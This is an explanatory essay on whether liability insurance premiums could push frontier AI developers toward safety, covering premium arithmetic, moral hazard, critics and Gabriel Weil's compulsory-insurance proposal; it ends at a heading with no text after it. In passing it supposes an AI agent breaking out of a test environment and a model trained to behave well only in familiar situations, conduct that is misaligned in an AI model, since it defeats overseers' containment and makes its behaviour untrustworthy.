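# Whether Insurance Premiums Can Be Large Enough to Change What Frontier AI Developers Do

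## How an insurance premium could affect a safety decision

Under a liability insurance policy, an insurer agrees to pay damages that the policyholder owes others, up to a fixed sum, in return for a yearly fee called the premium. Drivers, builders and carriers of hazardous waste often have to hold such policies by law. Some legal scholars and people in the insurance industry want a similar requirement for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They hope that developers who take more risks would pay higher premiums, giving them a reason to be careful before anyone gets hurt.

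Scholars disagree about how often insurance makes companies safer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, traces a long-running debate in which one side points to insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and the other to insurers that underpriced risk or helped clients hide information. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk.) A premium large enough to change how a trucking firm operates may have little effect on a frontier developer with tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue. The effect depends on what the insurer covers, how it sets the premium, and how much the developer saves by taking a precaution.

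### Who sues and who pays

Most of the best-known lawsuits come from families. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Another couple sued OpenAI over their 19-year-old son's fatal overdose (Ticong, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*, 2026). People who never used the product can sue as well. A homicide victim's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in the first wrongful-death suit to tie a chatbot to a killing (Fortune, 2025).

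The liability rule affects how much a developer can expect to pay. In the standard economic account, set out in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a firm under strict liability pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell short of a standard the court chooses.

Several ordinary business policies might cover such claims. Trout lists technology errors-and-omissions cover (for bad advice, faulty code or a botched transaction), general liability cover (for injury or property damage when a model sits inside a physical product) and cyber cover, which would apply less often. Few of these policies mention AI, so insurers can dispute a claim. The policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

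Even when the insurer accepts a claim, it pays only part of the loss. For example, a hypothetical developer might have a policy with a $50 million deductible, which is the first part of any loss and is paid by the developer, and a $500 million limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. If a court awards $1 billion, the developer pays the first $50 million, the insurer pays the next $500 million, and the developer pays the remaining $450 million, so the developer bears half of the loss. If it cannot find that money, the victims are not fully compensated. Economists call such a developer judgment-proof, meaning that the threat of damages does not fully deter it because it cannot pay them in full.

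An insurer can owe less than a policy's overall limit, because many policies also have a lower limit for each claim. Trout gives the example of a technology company with a $5 million per-claim limit that faces 50 lawsuits over a single data breach. The insurer owes at most $5 million in total, because all 50 suits arose from one error and count as one claim. A flaw in a widely used model could produce the same pattern on a larger scale.

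### How insurers set the premium

An insurer sells a promise whose cost it will learn only later, so it has to price on expectations. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for actuaries, write the premium as the sum of losses, the expense of handling claims, the expense of selling and running policies, and profit. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles* (2021) also counts the cost of capital, which is the return that investors want on the money an insurer holds in case of a bad year. Everything in that sum beyond the losses themselves can go under one name, loading. The premium is then

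**premium = premium rate × limit = expected loss + loading**

In this equation, expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by the amount the insurer would pay. The premium rate is the premium as a percentage of the limit. Reinsurers, who insure other insurers, call this ratio the "rate on line". IRMI's insurance glossary entry *Rate on line* gives the example of a $2 million premium for $10 million of catastrophe cover, which is a rate of 20%.

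Assume the invented developer has a 2% chance each year of a loss that uses up the whole $500 million limit, and no smaller claims. The expected loss is 2% × $500 million = $10 million a year. If loading adds 50%, or $5 million, the premium is $15 million and the premium rate is 3%. These numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not a forecast of what insurers would charge.

### Why the difference in premium matters

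Suppose the developer takes a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of that loss from 2% to 1%. If the insurer notices and prices accurately, its expected loss falls from $10 million to $5 million. The premium falls by that $5 million plus whatever loading goes with it. With loading still at half of expected loss, the new premium is $7.5 million and the developer saves $7.5 million a year. (The saving would be nearer $5 million if the insurer had to hold the same capital against a 1% chance as against a 2% chance, which is quite possible for a rare, large loss.)

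An insurance premium rewards a developer for taking a precaution only through the premium differential, the gap between what a safer and a riskier developer pay for the same cover. An insurer that charged the same premium with or without the precaution would give the developer no reason to take it, whether that premium was $15 million or $100 million.

The limit caps the differential. Leaving loading aside, the saving equals the cut in probability multiplied by the limit, regardless of the total harm to society. If the accident would do an assumed $50 billion of damage, halving its probability is worth $500 million a year to society (1% × $50 billion). The insurer still saves $5 million, or one cent for each dollar of social benefit. A precaution that reduced the damage from $50 billion to $5 billion without making the accident less likely would save the insurer nothing, provided the developer's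 liability exceeded the limit in both cases. The premium also excludes harm for which no court would award damages.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) gives a household-sized example. A person with $100,000 in assets and no insurance gains $100 from cutting the risk of a ruinous accident by 0.1 percentage points, because $100,000 is all that person can lose. If the person has $500,000 of cover from an insurer who can see the precaution, the premium falls by $500. If the accident would do $1 million of harm, the same precaution is worth $1,000 to society. The insurance makes the incentive five times as strong, but still only half as strong as it should be.

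### When a firm takes a precaution

In Shavell's basic model, a firm chooses the level of care that makes the cost of care plus expected liability as small as possible. If it buys full cover and the insurer can observe its care, a fair premium simply takes the place of expected liability in that sum, and the firm chooses the same care as before. A frontier developer has more to weigh, above all the cost of releasing a model later than its rivals. A self-interested developer will therefore adopt a precaution when

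**premium saving + reduction in the losses it keeps + other benefits > direct cost + commercial cost of delay**

All the terms are yearly, so a one-off cost must be spread over the years in which the precaution works. "Other benefits" includes keeping customers because the product is more reliable. These benefits vary a lot with the kind of harm. Trout argues that competition already pushes developers to fix faults that customers encounter often, such as made-up answers, but that working to prevent rare catastrophes gives them no clear market advantage.

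The hypothetical developer can pay outside experts to attack its model and look for dangerous behaviour. This costs an assumed $4 million a year and causes no delay, since its own engineers can keep working. If the testing halves the 2% risk, the developer saves $7.5 million in premiums. It would also bear $500 million of the $1 billion loss itself, so halving the risk saves it another 1% × $500 million = $5 million. With an assumed $1 million of other benefits, the total is $13.5 million. This exceeds the $4 million cost, so under the rule the developer buys the testing.

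Now suppose the developer can get the same reduction only by holding back a new model for a month each year, at a cost of $5 million in direct expenses and $300 million in lost profit. The benefits are still $13.5 million and the cost is $305 million, so the developer releases on time. Even if the delay removed the risk entirely, the developer would gain only $26 million, made up of its whole $15 million premium, the $10 million in losses it keeps, and the $1 million of other benefits.

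In the cheap case, however, a developer able to pay the full $1 billion would have bought the testing even without insurance, because it would gain 1% × $1 billion = $10 million from the testing, plus the $1 million of other benefits. Insurance changes such a developer's decision only for precautions that cost between $11 million and $13.5 million, and that range exists only because of the loading.

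The result is different for a developer with, say, $100 million to lose. Without insurance, it would gain $1 million (1% × $100 million) plus the other $1 million from testing that costs $4 million, so it turns the testing down. If it were insured on the same terms and paid the premium out of current income, it would also save $7.5 million on the premium, so it would accept. Economists who recommend compulsory insurance have usually had in mind firms with this little to lose. Trout found little evidence that the major AI developers are such firms, and bases the case for insurance on other distortions, such as the race for market share.

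### What happens when the insurer cannot see the precaution

The rule above includes a premium saving because the insurer is assumed to know whether the developer tests its models. If the insurer cannot tell, it has to charge the same premium either way, so the rule no longer includes that saving. The table shows the yearly benefit of halving the risk in each case, using the assumed figures above.

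| Developer | No insurance | Insured, premium reflects the precaution | Insured, premium ignores the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $1 billion | $11 million | $13.5 million | $6 million |
| Has $100 million to lose | $2 million | $9.5 million | $2 million |

Without insurance, the richer developer would take a precaution that costs $8 million. With insurance whose premium doesn't depend on the precaution, it would not, because the insurer would bear half of the loss that the precaution prevents. This weaker incentive to avoid a loss that someone else will pay for is called moral hazard.

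Insurers leave some of the loss with the client in large part because of moral hazard. Winter (2023) explains in a survey of the theory that moral hazard leads to contracts that cover less than the full loss, through a deductible or co-insurance, in which the client pays a share of every claim. That share preserves some of the client's incentive to take care, which is where the $6 million in the table comes from. Shavell concludes that liability insurance "translates and modifies, but does not eliminate" this incentive.

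A less obvious kind of moral hazard affects firms that an accident would bankrupt even if they were insured. In an example from Shavell, a person with $200,000 faces a possible $1 million liability and buys $500,000 of cover for $30,000. An accident would bankrupt this person with or without the policy, but after paying the premium, the person has only $170,000 left to lose and so has a little less reason to be careful.

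An article from the Cato Institute argues the opposite, that insurance can reduce moral hazard because it turns a vague threat of liability into a concrete price. This is plausible for managers who would otherwise give little thought to a 2% risk. But it depends on the premium changing in response to what they do, so the argument belongs in the middle column of the table.

### Care and activity

A premium that ignores precautions can still have some effect on safety, because a firm can reduce risk by doing less of something as well as by doing it more carefully. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) introduced this distinction between activity, which is how much of something a firm does, and care, which is how cautiously the firm does it. Driving is the usual example. *Sharing Residual Liability* notes that someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely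 to have an accident as an equally attentive person who drives 1,000. For a frontier developer, care would include testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Activity would include how many models it runs, how many users they serve, and how many tasks it lets them carry out unsupervised.

Insurers can measure how much a company does much more easily than how careful it is. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points to cyber insurance, where crude proxies such as company size, scale of deployment and economic sector have been good enough to keep the business profitable. A premium based on those proxies rises as the company does more. Suppose the invented developer's model carries out 10 billion tasks a year and the insurer sets the $15 million premium in proportion. Each thousand tasks then adds $1.50 to the bill. This gives the developer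 a reason to drop any use that earns less than $1.50 per thousand tasks, but not to make the remaining uses safer.

Shavell shows how requiring assets or insurance can improve matters even when taking care doesn't reduce the risk. Suppose an activity has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10. Some people would gain 15 from the activity and others only 5. Those with assets under 50 face an expected liability of less than 5, so they all go ahead. If everyone must have assets or insurance to cover the full 100, taking part has an expected cost of 10. People who gain 15 still take part if they can afford the premium, while those who gain 5 stop, which is the right result because the expected harm exceeded their gain.

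Premiums restrain a firm only to the extent that it is liable for the harm it causes. If courts apply a negligence rule perfectly, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Its insurer then has almost nothing to charge for, however much the firm expands.

### Large for the company, or large for the precaution

Arguments about AI insurance often confuse the size of the premium relative to the company with the size of the differential relative to the cost of a particular precaution. Either can be large while the other is small. If the invented developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, its $15 million premium is 0.075% of revenue, and the chief executive might never consider it. Yet the $7.5 million differential is nearly twice the cost of the outside testing, so the manager who runs the testing budget could well care about it. A $500 million premium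 that every developer paid regardless of its conduct would be 2.5% of revenue. The chief executive would certainly notice it and might cut back the business or try to avoid buying the cover, but the premium would give the developer no financial reason to do more testing.

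## The view that premiums are too small to matter

Some critics expect an insurance premium to be trivial next to what a frontier developer can gain by moving fast, and expect very little of it to depend on how safely the developer behaves. They also expect it to leave out the worst harms altogether. No single writer makes this whole case. The best-known test of the first point comes from Trout, who favours insurance. The argument that premiums will depend little on safety comes mainly from Daniel Schwarcz, a scholar of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, a scholar of cybersecurity policy, who expect little from insurance.

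### What developers think they are competing for

Delaying an ordinary product risks lost sales, but people who run AI companies often describe much larger stakes. Trout cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has predicted a disruption ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Trout takes such leaders at their word and assumes they believe that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) will decide humanity's fate. Someone who carries on despite odds like Amodei's is unlikely to stop because of insurance premiums.

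Premiums also look small next to the sums developers are willing to risk. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion" dollars would be very unfortunate but that building too slowly was the bigger risk (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). A premium of $500 million would be 0.25% of $200 billion. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei worried that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very difficult to impose any restraints on it.

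Start-ups have a more ordinary reason to hurry, since many lose money and depend on investors who expect rapid growth. Trout argues that a start-up that stalls may have to close or sell itself to owners who will push harder, so its managers probably fear falling behind more than they fear a rare lawsuit. Trout thinks the race already limits safety work, and cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after releasing the model.

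In the October 2026 filing for its initial public offering, Anthropic warned investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list almost every possible risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic skimps on testing.

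Still, a developer can care about small sums even if they don't change its strategy. Zuckerberg was talking about data centres and other infrastructure, which Meta hopes will make money. A company that risks $200 billion on data centres will still negotiate the price of electricity. Similarly, the hypothetical developer from the previous section would never hold back a model for a month to save $7.5 million on its premium, but it might well spend $4 million on outside testing to get the same saving. The race is a strong reason to doubt that premiums will persuade developers to take precautions that delay a release, but a much weaker reason to doubt it for precautions that only cost money.

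### Trout's cash test

Trout offers a thought experiment. Suppose OpenAI and xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident. Would Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Musk act much differently? What if the sum were $80 billion? Trout expects not. (The $20 billion is roughly the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company.)

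Trout was asking whether developers take too much risk because they are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. If that were the main problem, forcing them to keep more money at stake should make them noticeably more careful. Trout's hunch that it wouldn't is a reason to think other pressures matter more, above all the race between developers. Applying this test to premiums requires a further inference, because a developer still owns the cash it holds but loses the money it pays in premiums.

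The difference in size between the cost of holding cash and the cost of a premium supports the critics. Holding cash costs a company the gap between what its investors want to earn and what the cash earns in the bank. If that gap is 6 percentage points, holding $20 billion costs 6% × $20 billion = $1.2 billion a year, and holding $80 billion costs $4.8 billion. The smaller figure is 80 times the hypothetical developer's $15 million premium. If a cost of $1.2 billion a year would not change what Altman and Musk do, a $15 million premium presumably would not either.

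But the cash requirement stays at $20 billion however carefully the company behaves. Extra care only makes the company less likely to lose that money. Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss from 2% to 1%. On average that saves the company $200 million a year (1% × $20 billion), but in most years it would notice nothing, because no accident would have happened either way. If an insurer covered the same loss and priced it accurately, the precaution would lower the annual premium by at least $200 million. A perfectly rational company would value the two savings about equally, but an overconfident founder who assumes the accident will never happen would care only about the lower premium.

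So the test is decent evidence that a flat premium would change little, but poor evidence about a premium that falls when the developer takes precautions. It is also one scholar's intuition about how two executives run their companies overall, rather than about small decisions such as whether to pay for testing.

Trout argues that each developer underinvests in safety research because rivals get much of the benefit, and that each can free-ride on the others' efforts to protect the industry's reputation. An insurer that covered all of them could fund the research and police careless developers. This case for insurance doesn't depend on premiums being a financial burden to developers.

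### Why a high premium might not reward safety

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers will set premiums mostly by a company's size and industry, the crude proxies that cyber insurers already use. Customers would then learn that spending on safety won't lower their premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff are more concerned about this than about how large the premiums are.

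One of their reasons is a lack of data. Companies rarely have to report AI incidents and have good reason to hide them, so insurers see a small and unrepresentative sample. Sometimes nobody can tell whether AI played a part, for example when a criminal uses it to write malware. The technology also changes so quickly that last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and may become frequent enough for insurers to model.

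An insurer could try to make up for missing data by inspecting the developer, but most insurers don't employ the specialists this takes. Schwarcz and Wolff add in a second piece, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), that brokers and clients will press for unintrusive assessments, and that an insurer who insists on a closer look could lose the customer to a competitor. Even a determined inspector might not know what to look for, because experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

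Poor assessment shrinks the premium differential, as the hypothetical developer's policy can show. Suppose the insurer relies on a questionnaire that asks whether the developer pays for outside testing. Good testing halves the 2% yearly risk of a $500 million claim, but assume that only one in five developers who answer "yes" do it well, and the rest get no benefit. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges them all for the average:

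**(0.2 × $5 million) + (0.8 × $10 million) = $9 million**

The expected loss on a developer that answers "no" is $10 million. With loading at half of expected loss, the premium is $15 million for that developer and $13.5 million for one that answers "yes". The discount has shrunk from $7.5 million to $1.5 million, and a developer gets it for answering "yes", whether or not its testing is any good. If the insurer is nervous about AI in general and adds a flat $30 million to every policy, the premiums roughly triple, to $45 million and $43.5 million, but the discount is still $1.5 million.

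*AI Insurance Won't Save You*, a security consultant's post on the Shostack + Friends Blog (last updated in April 2026), describes how insurers often don't check a customer's answers until the customer makes a claim, because checking is expensive, and may then refuse to pay if an answer is wrong. The post is about businesses that buy cover for the AI they use, but a frontier developer could face the same treatment. Fear of a refusal might make the developer answer more carefully, but it wouldn't make the premium more accurate.

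A premium can also fall when the customer is no safer, because a liability insurer saves money when its customer loses fewer lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff worry that insurers will bring in lawyers to shield incident reports from the courts, or require symbolic safeguards that look good to a judge. A large premium differential that rewarded these practices would not improve safety and might make accidents harder to learn from.

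Supporters of insurance accept much of this. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* concedes that insurers can't effectively encourage good behaviour until they can model a technology's risks accurately, which they can't yet do for frontier AI. Trout replies that the information is easier to get than critics suppose, since people can attack a running AI system quite cheaply, which was never true of a nuclear power plant. Trout also finds that insurers work much harder to reduce losses with large commercial clients than with small ones. An insurer could reasonably spend $1 million inspecting a developer that pays a $15 million premium, but not a shop that pays a few thousand dollars.

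This is a fair objection to the comparison with cyber insurance, where many customers are small. But with only a handful of customers, an insurer could inspect every frontier developer and still see too few serious accidents to learn which precautions prevent them.

Better reporting would help somewhat. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) is pessimistic about using past data to model the most important future risks, but suggests disclosure rules could expand the range of risks insurers can price. Schwarcz and Wolff also want mandatory reporting, partly because insurers could use the data, but they don't think governments should wait for insurers to collect it.

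### Can a crude premium slow the race?

Trout also argues that premiums can help even if insurers never measure developers' care very well. The race probably leads developers to release products faster and more widely than is good for society, and even a crude premium restrains activity because it rises with the scale of the business.

The strength of this restraint depends on the size of the premium, so the critics' first complaint applies here too. The hypothetical developer's $15 million premium adds 75 cents to the cost of each $1,000 of sales, and a company racing for market share seems very unlikely to turn customers away over that. A $500 million premium would add $25, which might end some uses with thin profit margins. Premiums that don't depend on a developer's precautions therefore have to be much larger to do any good.

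The effect of a premium also depends on what the insurer bases it on. A developer might run its newest and least understood model only inside the company for months before selling access to it. If the premium were proportional to revenue, the developer would pay nothing extra for that model during those months, but would pay heavily for an older model with millions of users and a long safety record. The insurer could base the premium on computing power instead, but it would need figures that developers may prefer to keep private.

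### Harms that the premium leaves out

Even an insurer with perfect information would charge only for the losses it had agreed to pay, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to exclude or cap the largest ones. Insurers normally protect themselves by selling to customers in different places and industries, so that one disaster can't hit them all. That works badly when most customers rely on the same few AI models, because a flaw in one model could lead many of them to file claims at once. Insurers have already begun to pull back from covering AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, describes them as regulating AI "by withdrawal" in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

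At least one likely buyer, Anthropic, doubts that full cover is available. In its share filing, it warned investors that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes. It also told them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

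Removing the exclusions and raising the limit would not entirely solve the problem, because an insurer can be judgment-proof too. An insurer with $10 billion of capital might promise to pay for a $100 billion disaster that has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected harm is 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million a year. The insurer's owners can lose only their $10 billion, so their expected loss is $10 million a year. If regulators let them, they could charge just over a tenth of the expected harm and still expect to make money.

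Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants compulsory insurance for AI developers, accepts that extreme but very unlikely catastrophes are "unlikely to affect the premium", and would keep public oversight for them (*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, 2026). But Weil replies that developers prevent small and large accidents in much the same ways. Better security against model theft, stronger containment during testing and closer monitoring of AI agents would reduce ordinary claims and also make a catastrophe less likely. Weil cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Weil's account, the breach exposed weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, and the gravest scenarios would involve the same failures.

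The overlap probably exists for security and monitoring, although a premium based only on the smaller losses will still lead developers to spend too little on either. The overlap is less clear for long-term research into controlling AI systems much more capable than today's. Weil notes that insurers sell commercial liability cover one year at a time. If a developer spends $50 million on research that might prevent a disaster in five years, its insurer has almost no reason to lower this year's premium.

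## The view that premiums matched to the risk would change behaviour

Gabriel Weil begins his case for insurance by criticising the use of auditors. Several American proposals would have private firms check how well frontier developers manage their risks, and the developer would usually choose and pay the firm. Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated and so had reason to be lenient. An auditor may lose a client if it fails a model, and if it passes a dangerous one, it may lose some of its reputation but doesn't pay for the damage.

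Weil wants liability insurers to assess the safety of AI models, because they would pay the claims. They would lose money if they charged too little and lose customers if they charged too much. Fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that began in 1894 and became Underwriters Laboratories because they needed honest assessments of electricity, then a new and dangerous technology. Car insurers fund crash-prevention ratings today for much the same reason. Under a compulsory scheme for AI, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would judge which models were safe, with help from any specialists they hired.

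### How soon an insurer learns that its price is wrong

This argument works best for frequent claims, because an insurer that underprices them soon finds out. With rare losses, it might not find out for decades. Suppose the hypothetical developer has a 4% chance each year of using up its $500 million limit, but a careless insurer assumes 2%. With loading at half of expected loss, the careless insurer quotes $15 million and a careful rival quotes $30 million. The careless insurer gets the business, and its chance of going ten years without such a claim is 0.96^10, or about 66%.

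Insurers face pressure to undercharge, because charging too much can lose them the customer at the next renewal, while charging too little will probably look like good judgment for years. This is uncomfortably close to the pressure Weil sees on auditors, although the insurer does eventually have to pay. Weil accepts that putting an insurer's money at risk isn't enough. The insurer also needs enough capital to cover the losses it has promised to pay, and the developer has to bear a share of them.

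### A charge on opacity

In Weil's scheme, insurers would set premiums from what they can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer deploys its models. They would charge more where the risk remained unclear. Weil calls this surcharge "a tax on opacity and misalignment" (misalignment means an AI system pursues aims its developer didn't intend). A developer could lower it most quickly by making its system easier to evaluate.

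For example, an insurer that suspects the hypothetical developer's risk is 2% but hasn't seen its internal tests might price it at 4% to be safe, making the premium $30 million. If the developer opens its records and they support the 2% figure, the premium falls to $15 million. That saving is twice what the developer would get for halving a 2% risk that the insurer already understood. The developer can get rid of this surcharge, unlike the flat $30 million that a nervous insurer might add to every policy.

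A high-risk developer might prefer to pay the surcharge rather than open its records, but the insurer may be able to work out its risk once safer developers open theirs. Suppose three developers have yearly risks of 1%, 2% and 6%. Each knows its own risk, but the insurer knows only that the average is 3%, so it quotes each of them $22.5 million. The safest developer opens its records to cut its premium to $7.5 million. The insurer can then calculate that the other two average 4%, and it raises their quote to $30 million. The 2% developer now opens its records too and pays $15 million. The insurer can infer that the last developer's risk is 6%, so it charges the matching premium of $45 million.

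This chain of disclosures depends on developers knowing how risky they are and being able to prove it. If nobody can tell whether a model's risk is 2% or 6%, every developer pays the surcharge and none can remove it by being open. Openness also creates a legal risk, since people who sue the developer may be able to obtain the records it prepared for its insurer.

Weil responds to doubts about measuring the risk by arguing that insurers need only "a price they are prepared to stand behind". Insurers covered satellite launches before satellites had a loss history, and nuclear reactors in the 1950s with very little experience of accidents. These cases show that insurers will sell cover under great uncertainty, but not that the early prices distinguished careful operators from careless ones, which is what matters for a developer's incentives.

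Weil has been more sceptical about taxes. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) called a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. An insurer has to estimate the same risk in advance. It has more reason to try hard than officials who set a tax or a premium, because it loses its own money if it guesses too low, but that doesn't make the risk measurable.

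### Yearly policies and new models

The insurer would cover the developer as a whole for a year at a time, so the developer wouldn't need a new policy for every model. Weil compares this to workers' compensation, where an employer pays a premium based on its estimated payroll and the insurer corrects the bill at the end of the year. The existing policy would cover routine model updates. The insurer would reassess the risk and the price (called re-underwriting) if the developer began a new frontier training run, released a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), or found capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated.

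Unlike a premium based on revenue, these triggers would cover a powerful model that the developer used only internally, because the training run would prompt a reassessment before the model earned anything. This timing matters because a developer that has already paid for the training run has every reason to use the resulting model. The trigger for unexpected capabilities is weaker, since the developer will often be the first to notice them and reporting them could raise its premium.

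Weil thinks an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford premiums that match its risks. If a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, Weil says, "that is the system working". But a premium that developers can easily afford is unlikely to slow them down. Both claims can hold only if careful developers can easily afford their premiums and reckless ones struggle to pay theirs, so the argument again depends on the premium differential.

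Slowing developers down is good for society only if the premium roughly matches the risk. An insurer that charges $30 million for an expected loss of $10 million might stop useful work. Insurers might also charge too little, since the premium leaves out the largest harms.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Weil hopes to attach compulsory insurance to a bill already in Congress. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would report at least every six months, and also within seven days of deciding that new capabilities had invalidated an earlier favourable assessment, much as Weil's insurer would reassess the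 developer. Weil says that linking this system to insurance would take only an amendment.

The bill would need substantial changes. It doesn't require insurance, and it has the developer hire the verifier, the arrangement Weil objects to. It also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury, whereas Weil's plan depends on the verifier paying for its mistakes. Read literally, the immunity clause might even let an insurer that acted as a licensed verifier refuse claims on its own policy. Congress would have to rewrite that clause and set a minimum amount of cover.

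The bill would still let states apply general laws that don't target AI developers, which should preserve most ordinary liability law. Weil and Arnold point out that without liability, premiums would stop tracking risk even if the law made insurance compulsory.

The FRONTIER Act was still pending in committee in early September, with no action since its introduction on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

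### When the same precautions prevent small and large harms

Weil concedes that the premium would still leave out the most extreme risks. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any private pool of money could cover. For such risks, Weil would require insurers to disclose their assessments and make them liable for false ones. Weil also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the losses from any catastrophe that one of them causes, which would give each a financial stake in how careful its rivals are. But the case for premiums rests mainly on the idea that some precautions against ordinary claims also guard against catastrophes.

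The overlap is most convincing when the same kind of failure can do either a little harm or a lot. An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment might damage one company's servers or attack a power grid. Better containment would help prevent both, so an insurer that covers only the server damage would still reward it with lower premiums. The July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is a reasonable example, though it is only one incident.

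But insurers would not reward all precautions equally. Security that stops ordinary criminals from stealing a model should reduce claims, so the developer would get a discount for it. Security that stops a foreign intelligence service costs much more, but the developer would get little or no discount for it. Policies usually exclude war-like acts, so the insurer may gain little from that extra protection.

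Some measures could reduce claims without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer might train its model until it stopped giving answers that lead to lawsuits. The premium would fall, but the training might have taught the model to behave well only in familiar situations.

The overlap ends when the necessary precaution is not to train or release a model at all. Suppose the hypothetical developer expects $3 billion in profit from a new model. An insurer certain that claims would reach the $500 million limit would still expect to pay only $500 million, and competition should keep the premium fairly close to that. The developer could pay the premium, release the model and still expect a large profit. The threat of liability for damages above the limit might stop the release, but that effect would not come from the premium. The insurer could also refuse to cover the model at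 any price. If insurance were compulsory, that would amount to a ban, and the size of the premium would no longer matter.

The FRONTIER Act would regulate developers more directly by allowing the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, responded to the July breach by seeking new language on containment.

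### Punitive damages for near misses

For catastrophes that no insurer can cover, Weil has long proposed a different incentive. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a developer's practices nearly caused a catastrophe. A court can't collect in full from a developer that a catastrophe has bankrupted, so it would charge for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident revealed it. The award would be large enough to make the developer bear the cost of the risk it had taken. In its simplest form, the sum is

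**punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × harm) ÷ chance of a near miss**

Suppose a developer's practices create a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. Suppose they also create a 5% yearly chance of a near miss that injures someone and leads to a lawsuit. The award for a near miss should then be $20 billion ($1 billion ÷ 5%). A precaution that halved both risks would save the developer an average of $500 million a year (2.5% × $20 billion). That is about 67 times the $7.5 million premium saving from halving the hypothetical developer's ordinary risk, and enough to justify a month's delay costing $305 million.

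Very little of this incentive would come through the premium. Some US states, including California, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so there the developer would bear the full $20 billion. Elsewhere, the insurer would pay only up to its $500 million limit. Halving the chance of a near miss would cut the insurer's expected loss by 2.5% × $500 million = $12.5 million, and the premium by $18.75 million with loading. For a developer rich enough to pay the award, the damages would provide nearly all the incentive. A poorer developer would need insurance to make the threat of damages credible, but the limit would have to be much closer to $20 billion.

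American courts may not be able to make such awards. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the near miss did $20 million of harm, a $20 billion award would be a thousand times the compensation. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. It would have evidence from a real accident, but the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

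Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. This works against charging opaque developers higher premiums, because the records a developer uses to get a lower premium could also help someone win $20 billion from it. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but the fine for failing to do so is at most $1 million a day, which would take almost 55 years to add up to $20 billion.

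## The view that conditions of cover matter more than price

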